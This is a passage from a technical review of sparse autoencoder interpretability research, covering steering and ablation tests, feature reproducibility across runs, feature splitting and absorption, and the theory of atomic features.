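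Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v, the measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

which is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for one that fires equally on ten. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

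Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and SAEs trained on chess-playing transformers found much more meaningful structure when the transformer was trained. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap narrows in larger models, and that board games differ from language, where many meaningful concepts are rare and often tied to particular words. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

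The random-model control weakens the score as evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is meaningless. A model trained to predict text is likely to use the same structure that a random model merely passes along. A feature for "river" could therefore have the same label and score in both models but be important only in the trained one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model but fixes parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. The trained parts of the SAE can apparently adapt well enough to produce features that are easy to label.

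*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes scoring features without labels, so that a badly written label doesn't lower a good feature's score. This would probably not solve the problem with random models, because a feature for a single word is easy to recognize with or without a label.

### Ablation and steering

None of these tests shows what a feature does to the output. To find out, researchers change the feature's strength and let the model continue. They replace the strength of feature i with a chosen value α, decode the new code, and add the reconstruction error back. Since the decoder is linear, the result is

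$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Adding the error back ensures that the intervention changes only this feature.

Ablation sets α to zero, which gives $x' = x - z_i u_i$. In the earlier example with x = (2, 4), only feature 3 was active, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 4.4. Ablating it gives (2, 4) − (2.64, 3.52) = (−0.64, 0.48), which is exactly the reconstruction error. The feature's effect on a possible next token y is the change in that token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

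$$\text{effect}_i(y) = \text{score}(y \mid x) - \text{score}(y \mid x - z_i u_i).$$

Steering raises the strength instead. Setting feature 3 to α = 10 in the example gives (5.36, 8.48). Researchers also steer by adding a fixed multiple of $u_i$ regardless of the feature's current strength.

Ablating a feature shows whether it contributes to the output on a given text, but has no effect where the feature is inactive. Steering shows what happens when the feature is stronger than normal, which may differ from what it does at its usual strength. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three supposed reasoning features at twice their maximum strength, accuracy on the science test GPQA fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Such a drop may only show that the steering disrupted the model.

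A feature's effect can also be less specific than its label. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire on the same token, so a labeling procedure would give them different names. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction at tokens where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same test word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). The labels would differ because the features fire on different tokens, but in a mean feature vector the two entries would have nearly the same influence on the output.

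Benchmarks that combine many ablations can also be unreliable. Chanin audited the standard suite, SAEBench, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of its measures, which test whether ablating selected features removes a targeted concept, failed several checks, and Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

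*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known negative result on steering. It tests two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using concepts taken from existing SAE labels. The two tasks are to detect whether a text contains a concept and to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

In the detection task, the SAE feature whose label matched the concept had an average AUC of 0.695. A much simpler method, difference in means, takes the average activation of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. Its average AUC was 0.942. When Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature by how well it performed on labeled examples, instead of by the feature's own label, the SAE's AUC rose to 0.917. So the SAE usually had a feature that could detect the concept fairly well,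 but often it was not the one with the matching label.

For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\frac{3}{1/r_{\text{concept}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{fluency}}},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. SAE features averaged 0.165, difference in means 0.239, and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, 0.615. Simply asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Choosing SAE features by their detection performance did not help here, with an average of 0.157. A feature can thus be good at detecting a concept and bad at producing it.

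Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They computed each feature's firing rate in every post and tested how well a high rate predicted each tag. After removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept up to 50 of the best-matching pairs of features and tags per forum.

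With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums. Prompting was still better overall, but its lead mostly disappeared on the rating for including the concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their usual Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The improvement largely remained without filtering features by their likely effect on the output, so matching a feature to a tag by when it fired was often enough to predict what it would do.

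Several changes could account for the improvement. The new labels are simple topics, which also made prompting more successful. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each feature separately. They also picked the features that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench started from a given list of concepts. These features steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels. The newer result therefore shows that some features have the effect their labels describe, but not that a randomly chosen label is likely to describe its feature's effect correctly.

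Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because chat models are trained to follow instructions. The comparison with prompting matters for controlling a model, but for interpreting a feature, it matters more whether the output changes as the label predicts. A feature can pass that test and still control the model less well than a prompt does.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

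Ablation and steering require running the model on many texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, first read a feature's likely role from the weights alone, then use ablation to check it. For every token v in the vocabulary, they compute

$$\text{input}_i(v) = w_i \cdot e_v, \qquad \text{output}_i(v) = \text{norm}(u_i) \cdot o_v.$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder, and $e_v$ is the vector the model looks up for token v at the start. The model uses the vector $o_v$ to compute the token's score at the end, and norm is the rescaling it applies just before that. A token with a high input value tends to activate the feature, while a high output value means the feature directly raises the token's score.

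Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features met all three criteria on the output side. That share depends heavily on the cutoffs, which were set at the median of each measure in one layer. If the three measures were unrelated, 12.5% of that layer's features would pass.

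In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had a clear set of output tokens, while over half did in the last layer. Clear sets of input tokens were common in the early layers but almost absent after the first third of the model. A label based on the words that activate an early-layer feature is therefore likely to reveal little about the feature's direct effect on the output.

Ablation supported the predictions. Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time and measured how much the score of each feature's top output token changed. They compared this with the effect of removing a non-semantic feature that was active on the same token and had a decoder direction of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. However, they tested each feature on the prompt where it fired most strongly, so its effect at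 ordinary strengths could be much smaller.

Even a coherent set of output tokens can leave a feature's effect ambiguous. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". The label "trust" would identify the topic, but not whether the feature makes the model more likely to express trust or doubt.

Other features mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Liu and Deng identified them by passing decoder directions through the weights that the next layer uses to match tokens. Some features strongly influence which earlier tokens the current token attends to, and others make a token attract attention from later ones. Ablating these features changed the predicted attention pattern far more than ablating comparable features, with median ratios of at least 43 for the first role and 9 for the second. Such a feature can affect the answer without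 raising the score of any recognizable word, and a label written from passages of text would not describe this role.

### How label errors affect averages

Missed and mistaken firings both enter the mean. Suppose a share c of a text's tokens concern threats, and a feature labeled "threats" fires on a share s of those tokens with average strength a. It also fires by mistake on a share f of the other tokens with average strength b. Its expected mean is

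$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{z}_i] = c\,s\,a + (1-c)\,f\,b.$$

Suppose a feature labeled "threats" fires on 90% of the tokens that concern threats, with an average activation of 10, and on 0.5% of other tokens, with an average activation of 4. If 1% of the tokens in a text concern threats, correct firings contribute 0.09 to the feature's mean and mistaken ones about 0.02. If only 0.1% do, correct firings contribute 0.009, less than half as much as the mistaken ones. A feature that is wrong on only one ordinary token in 200 can therefore have a mean that mostly reflects other content. Averaging over a longer text reduces random variation in the mean but does not reduce this bias.

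Comparing two collections removes the bias only if the feature's errors are equally common in both. If the feature detects 90% of threats in English and 30% in French, its mean will be about three times as high in English for the same content, ignoring mistaken firings. Before interpreting such a difference, a researcher can examine a random sample of the feature's firings in both collections, including weak ones, and check whether it fires on passages that clearly contain the concept.

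Even a perfectly accurate label would not turn a mean into a measure of influence. For small changes, the effect of ablating feature i throughout a prompt on an output score is approximately

$$\sum_t z_{t,i}\,(u_i \cdot g_t),$$

which has the same form as the weights in an attribution graph, with $g_t$ now describing the output score's sensitivity at token t. Consider again feature A with strengths 2, 2, 2, 2 and feature B with strengths 8, 0, 0, 0, both with a mean of 2. Suppose that for both features $u_i \cdot g_t$ is 0.5 at the last token and zero elsewhere. Feature A then contributes 1 to the score and feature B contributes nothing.

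## Whether different autoencoders find the same features

A feature can match its label and affect the output as expected, yet be missing from another SAE trained on the same model. This should not happen if features were the model's own units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it has three testable properties.

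| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only one such set exists | Train a second SAE from a different random start and look for the same features |
| Complete | The set leaves nothing out | Add features from a wider SAE and check whether the reconstruction improves |
| Atomic | No unit consists of smaller units | Try to write each decoder direction as a sum of a few others |

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that getting the same dictionary from every run is a "bare minimum" requirement for high-stakes uses such as steering and oversight.

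### Retraining from a different random start

Features have no fixed order, so feature 7 in one SAE may correspond to feature 20,311 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match features between SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both runs give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

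The threshold of 0.7 cosine similarity is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features counted as shared can still differ noticeably.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

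The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but some had accurate labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE fired on word fragments, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

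Other studies report higher agreement, partly because they measure it differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists three measures: the average similarity of each feature to its best match, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose use. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations with suitable design choices. Many features could still fall below 0.7 with that average.

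### Which features recur

Comparing two SAEs can show only whether a feature recurred once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of features were "stable", meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

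The SAE's design makes a large difference:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The older L1 design finds the most reproducible features but reconstructs activations worst. Longer training makes TopK features more reproducible, but the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

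Unstable features matter less than their number suggests. On average, an unstable feature fires on 0.18% of tokens and a stable one on 0.44%. Given the shares in the table, stable features produce about 13 times as many firings in total, so they should dominate most averages. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing randomly chosen stable features from the codes hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many randomly chosen unstable ones. Features tied to massive activations seem to be an exception, since Delisle and Tan found that the most important of these rarely recurred.

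Many unstable features respond to surface details. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the machine-written labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Yet the directions of the unstable features together occupy nearly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in every SAE. If twenty concepts all lie in one plane, for example, an SAE can describe the plane with many different sets of directions, and which set it learns depends on its random start. Gerasimov and colleagues built such a case, with 80 ordinary concepts and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary concepts almost every time, but a feature for a concept in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

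Feature stability also distinguishes trained models from models with random weights, which automated interpretability scores often don't. Most features from a GPT-2 with random weights were unstable, although their labels could still score well.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single SAE which of its features other SAEs would also learn. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m for each of three values of k, the number of features that can be active at once. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features hardly ever fired, but even among those that fired more often, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, and an activation has a unique description only if any 2k feature directions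 are linearly independent. At k = 256, 2k equals 512, so sparsity can do little to narrow down the possible descriptions.

Six simple statistics, such as how often and how strongly a feature fires, predicted stability at k = 64 with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions were the most stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be. To rule out accidental matches in crowded regions, they compared when matched features fired. The typical correlation across tokens was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

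In all three retraining studies, the SAEs processed the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match, so two groups working independently should expect less agreement.

### Adding features from a wider SAE

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching", which means adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE lacked the information in an added feature, the reconstruction error falls. If it already had that information, the information is counted twice and the error rises.

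The earlier example with activation (2, 4) shows both outcomes. The SAE reconstructed it as (2.64, 3.52), with a squared error of 0.64. Adding a second copy of the active feature would give (5.28, 7.04) and raise the squared error to 20. Adding a new feature with direction (−0.8, 0.6) and strength 0.8 would give exactly (2, 4).

The main experiments used eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest direction in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE therefore lacked something it needed to reconstruct this text.

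Leask and colleagues repeated the comparison for each doubling of width up to 12,288, and each time adding the new features improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller SAEs were therefore all incomplete, and the results give no reason to think the largest one is complete.

Some features in a larger SAE overlap with those in a smaller one. Some of these are more specific versions of one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Others resemble several features of the smaller SAE. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and describe the blue square with one feature. The sparsity penalty favors the nine-feature dictionary, even though the combined features add no new information.

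### Breaking a feature into parts

If wide SAEs learn combinations of simpler features, it should be possible to split their features into those simpler ones. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 decoder directions.

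One of those 49,152 features fires on mentions of Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from parts labeled "science and scientists", "famous people", "space and astronomy", "German", "electricity" and "words starting with a capital E". So when the feature fires, it moves the activation in several directions shared with other people and subjects. A narrower SAE without an Einstein feature could describe much of the same content with several general features.

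Such decompositions carry information about the original features. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general parts captures. Two concepts can also have overlapping directions without either being made of the other, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The experiment is good evidence that wide SAEs contain many combined features, but weaker evidence that every specific feature is only a combination.

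Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is correct. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Splitting and absorption with first letters

Spelling has known answers that features can be checked against. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave Gemma 2 2B a word and asked for its first letter. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word, then looked for the Gemma Scope features that also identified the first letter.

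One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the researcher finds both features. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an additional feature as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

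Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, feature 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which detects variants of "short", fired instead.

The decoder direction of feature 1085 contains the missing information. It has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But on "short", feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating feature 1085 lowered the model's score for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's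 direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" has direction $v_S$, "short" has direction $v_h$, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. The activation at "short" is $v_S + v_h$. An SAE can describe it in two ways:

| | Directions | Code for "short" | Code for "sun" | L1 penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
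| Separate features | $v_S$ and $v_h$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Absorption | $v_S$ and $v_S + v_h$ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but with absorption only one feature is active for "short". If the SAE must keep every direction at length 1, the absorbing feature needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, which still gives a smaller penalty than the 2 without absorption. A penalty on the number of active features falls from 2 to 1 in either case.

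Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for intermediate degrees of absorption. Let δ run from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption), let p be the probability that both concepts are present, and let q be the probability that only the general one is. Without the length constraint, the expected penalty is

$$p\,(2 - \delta) + q.$$

The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

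In real text, the specific concept sometimes occurs without the general one. In a toy model where this happened 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. A mean feature vector would then understate the general concept even though its feature still fired.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general features do not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes their place. It also relies on ablating features at the word itself, which has little effect after layer 17 because attention has by then moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt. *SAEBench* (2025) instead compares each feature's contribution along the probe's direction, so its measure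 also works in later layers.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason SAEs with different random starts learn different features. Allowing more active features reduces absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also reduces the overlap between runs.

### The wrong number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that other values produce incorrect features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between short lists of active features and accurate reconstructions.

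Their simplest example has five concepts with perpendicular directions, and on average two are present at once. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up a component of the first. When the first concept instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those four features picked up a negative component of it. By the same logic, a feature for French poetry could contain some "negative Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

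Mixing happens because it improves the reconstruction. When the SAE has too few active features to represent every concept present, a feature reduces the average error by also covering part of a concept that is likely to occur alongside its own. In a larger example with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to 5 active features reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary.

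Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but mixing makes the features' decoder directions more similar because they share components. In the toy models, the average similarity between these directions was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probes restricted to a few features also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the ones that Google recommends for most tasks with Gemma Scope 2.

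An L0 of 200 is a rough guide, because similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0 for Gemma 2 2B, and the right value may differ between features. In the first-letter tests, features worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer. An L0 that is too high also produces mixed features, though many features stayed correct in the toy models.

These results make stability harder to use as a test of correctness. For TopK SAEs, a lower L0 makes features more reproducible but can make them less accurate. Mixing follows correlations in the data, which don't depend on the random initialization, so two SAEs trained with the same L0 could learn the same wrong features if that L0 is too low.

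### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest case that stable units exist despite this variation. They assume a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model has M "atomic" directions and its vector for any text is exactly a sum of at most K of them with nonnegative strengths. The directions must also meet the independence condition that makes each sum unique.

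Their first theorem states that these atoms are unique in a strong sense if texts combine them in every possible way. In that case, no other dictionary of any size can describe every text exactly with a lower maximum number of active features, and a dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K features for some text.

Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who often passes a tree next to a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree alone, they would then have to say something like "sidewalktree without sidewalk", which is no shorter than using separate words for both. Someone who describes varied situations is therefore better off with separate words for the parts.

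The theorem requires concepts to appear in varied combinations. The dictionary of nine colored shapes can use one feature per object instead of two without contradicting the theorem, because no object in that example is both blue and red, and "blue" and "square" always appear at the same strength. If the strengths varied independently, one "blue square" direction could not exactly represent both a pale blue square and a deep blue square. The theorem therefore excludes combined features only where concepts vary separately, and many concepts in language do not.

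The second theorem, the "recovery principle", concerns SAEs that are too small to hold all M atoms. If such an SAE has the right sparsity and a nearly optimal reconstruction, it still recovers the most common atoms in its training data. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom i is present in a text. An SAE with m features recovers atom i if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the probability of the j-th most common atom and C is a constant. An atom must therefore be common compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms for which the SAE has no room.

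If the frequencies fall as 1/j², the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows as the square root of m. Making the SAE 16 times as wide quadruples the number of guaranteed atoms but divides their share of the dictionary by four. This could reconcile the theory with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs have a smaller share of features in common.

The theory makes three predictions:

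- Many features of a small SAE should recur in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.
- A sufficiently wide SAE should have features for both general and specific concepts, including general features that disappeared at intermediate widths.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on vectors from two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072. In the 4,096-wide SAEs, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

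For the second prediction, they trained SAEs on different selections of the data, such as datasets with and without text from Wikipedia. Pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. As a baseline, they compared the datasets' principal components, and pairs of datasets shared at most 15% of these, usually about 1%. If the SAEs shared directions only because the datasets were similar overall, the principal components should have matched more often.

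The third prediction goes against the usual view that features only become narrower as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues tracked features for words beginning with "a". The table lists how often the best such feature fired on words with four beginnings.

| SAE width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

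At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general feature. At 131,072, the general feature again fired on nearly all of them, alongside the specific ones. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms. If an SAE has room for only one feature about pets, it learns a blend that covers all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature covers pets in general. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

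The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result more from an L0 that is too low than from width, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument. On this view, the Einstein feature combines several parts, which a wider SAE with a higher L0 should separate. Consistent with this, the typical similarity between the directions for different two-letter beginnings fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072.

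### How far the atomic theory reaches

The experiments use text embeddings, not residual-stream activations. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, which developers use for search and comparison. A residual-stream activation belongs to one token and also contains information about what the model will write next. Embeddings may be an easier case, since *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for SAEs on embeddings than for SAEs on language-model activations. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

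Gerasimov and colleagues found encouragingly that about half of their features for GPT-2's residual stream recurred almost every time, but they varied only the random start. We don't know whether 70% of residual-stream features would also recur after a 32-fold increase in width, and the combined features that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggest that the share might be lower.

The theorems also assume that every vector is exactly a sum of at most K atoms, and the recovery principle assumes that every text contains exactly K. The number probably varies across real texts, and SAEs for language models leave errors that larger dictionaries only partly remove. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that K need not be exactly right, but they do not show what happens if part of the vector has no sparse description.

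The proofs are computer-checked, so the open question is whether language models satisfy the postulate. Matching features do not settle this, since two SAEs could agree either because both find the model's atoms or because their shared training method responds to the same correlations. Negative results are also weak evidence against the theory, because the SAE used may always have been too narrow or had the wrong L0. The return of general features at large widths is more convincing evidence for the theory, because the usual account of splitting does not predict it.

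### The same prompt in different coordinates

Suppose one SAE has separate features for colors and shapes, and another has a feature for each colored shape. The directions for the individual colors and shapes are all perpendicular and have length 1. There are two prompts with two tokens each, and each token represents one object, with its color and shape at strength 1.

| Objects in the prompt | Mean code, separate features | Mean code, combined features |
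|---|---|---|
| Blue square, red circle | blue 0.5, red 0.5, square 0.5, circle 0.5 | blue square 0.71, red circle 0.71 |
| Blue circle, red square | blue 0.5, red 0.5, square 0.5, circle 0.5 | blue circle 0.71, red square 0.71 |

The prompts have identical mean feature vectors under the first SAE, giving a cosine similarity of 1, but share no features under the second, giving a similarity of 0. Both SAEs reconstruct every token perfectly, and all four mean feature vectors decode to the same average activation. The choice of SAE alone can therefore determine whether two prompts count as similar.

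Splitting can also hide a difference between two collections of prompts. Suppose a broad feature fires in 14% of the prompts in one collection and 6% in the other, with 1,000 prompts in each. With 65,536 features and a Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold at these rates is a gap of about 6.6 points, so the 8-point gap is significant. If a wider SAE replaces the feature with four equally common ones that never fire in the same prompt, each has a gap of 2 points. The threshold at these lower rates is about 3.4 points, so none of the four gaps is significant.

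Two autoencoders with matching dictionaries may still produce different codes, meaning the strengths they assign to each feature. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this on artificial activations with 3,072 known directions. A ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its feature strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. When they kept the dictionary and searched for the best strengths for each activation, the correlation rose to 0.975. In four vision and language settings with real activations, using such a search throughout training made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs, and codes 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six SAE designs. For averaged vectors, the consistency of the codes is more relevant than that of the dictionaries.

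The most direct safeguard is to repeat the analysis with SAEs that have different random starts and widths. If a "refusal" feature has a higher mean in one collection of prompts than in another, the researcher can look for features with similar decoder directions in the other SAEs, check that they fire on the same tokens, and test whether their means differ in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across random starts alongside reconstruction loss when evaluating SAEs, and notes that broad groups of related features may be more consistent than single features.

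Grouping can make results comparable between widths. If G is a set of features with similar directions, their joint contribution to the average reconstruction is

$$\sum_{i \in G} \bar{z}_i\,u_i.$$

This restores a broad feature that has split into several similar ones. It would not have helped with "short", because feature 1085 is not very similar to the "starts with S" direction and would not join the group. To include absorbed content, the researcher needs to know the concept's direction $p$ and add up $\bar{z}_i\,(u_i \cdot p)$ over all features. That sum equals the score of a linear probe on the average activation, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error, and the probe doesn't require an SAE.

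Public SAEs are rarely released with versions trained from different random seeds, so it is often difficult to repeat an analysis across seeds. Gemma Scope offers many widths and values of L0, but according to Paulo and Belrose, all of its SAEs were initialized with the same seed. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs. The predictor of Lim and colleagues could help to identify doubtful features in a single SAE. It worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as on the one it was developed on. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled its inputs for that model, which brought its AUC to 0.77. They tested it only on TopK SAEs for models with at most 410 million parameters.

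## Single neurons and multi-dimensional structures as rival units

Tests of whether features recur compare one direction with another, so they assume that the right unit is a single direction with a strength. Two lines of research challenge that assumption. One finds concepts that models represent in two or more dimensions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The other goes back to studying single neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace.

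### Concepts that need more than one direction

A concept that occupies a plane could be two separate concepts, since every point in a plane is a sum of vectors along two directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines when a multi-dimensional structure is "irreducible". A structure is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that exclude each other. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are both nonzero at most points and depend on each other. For example, if the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 1, the second must be 0.

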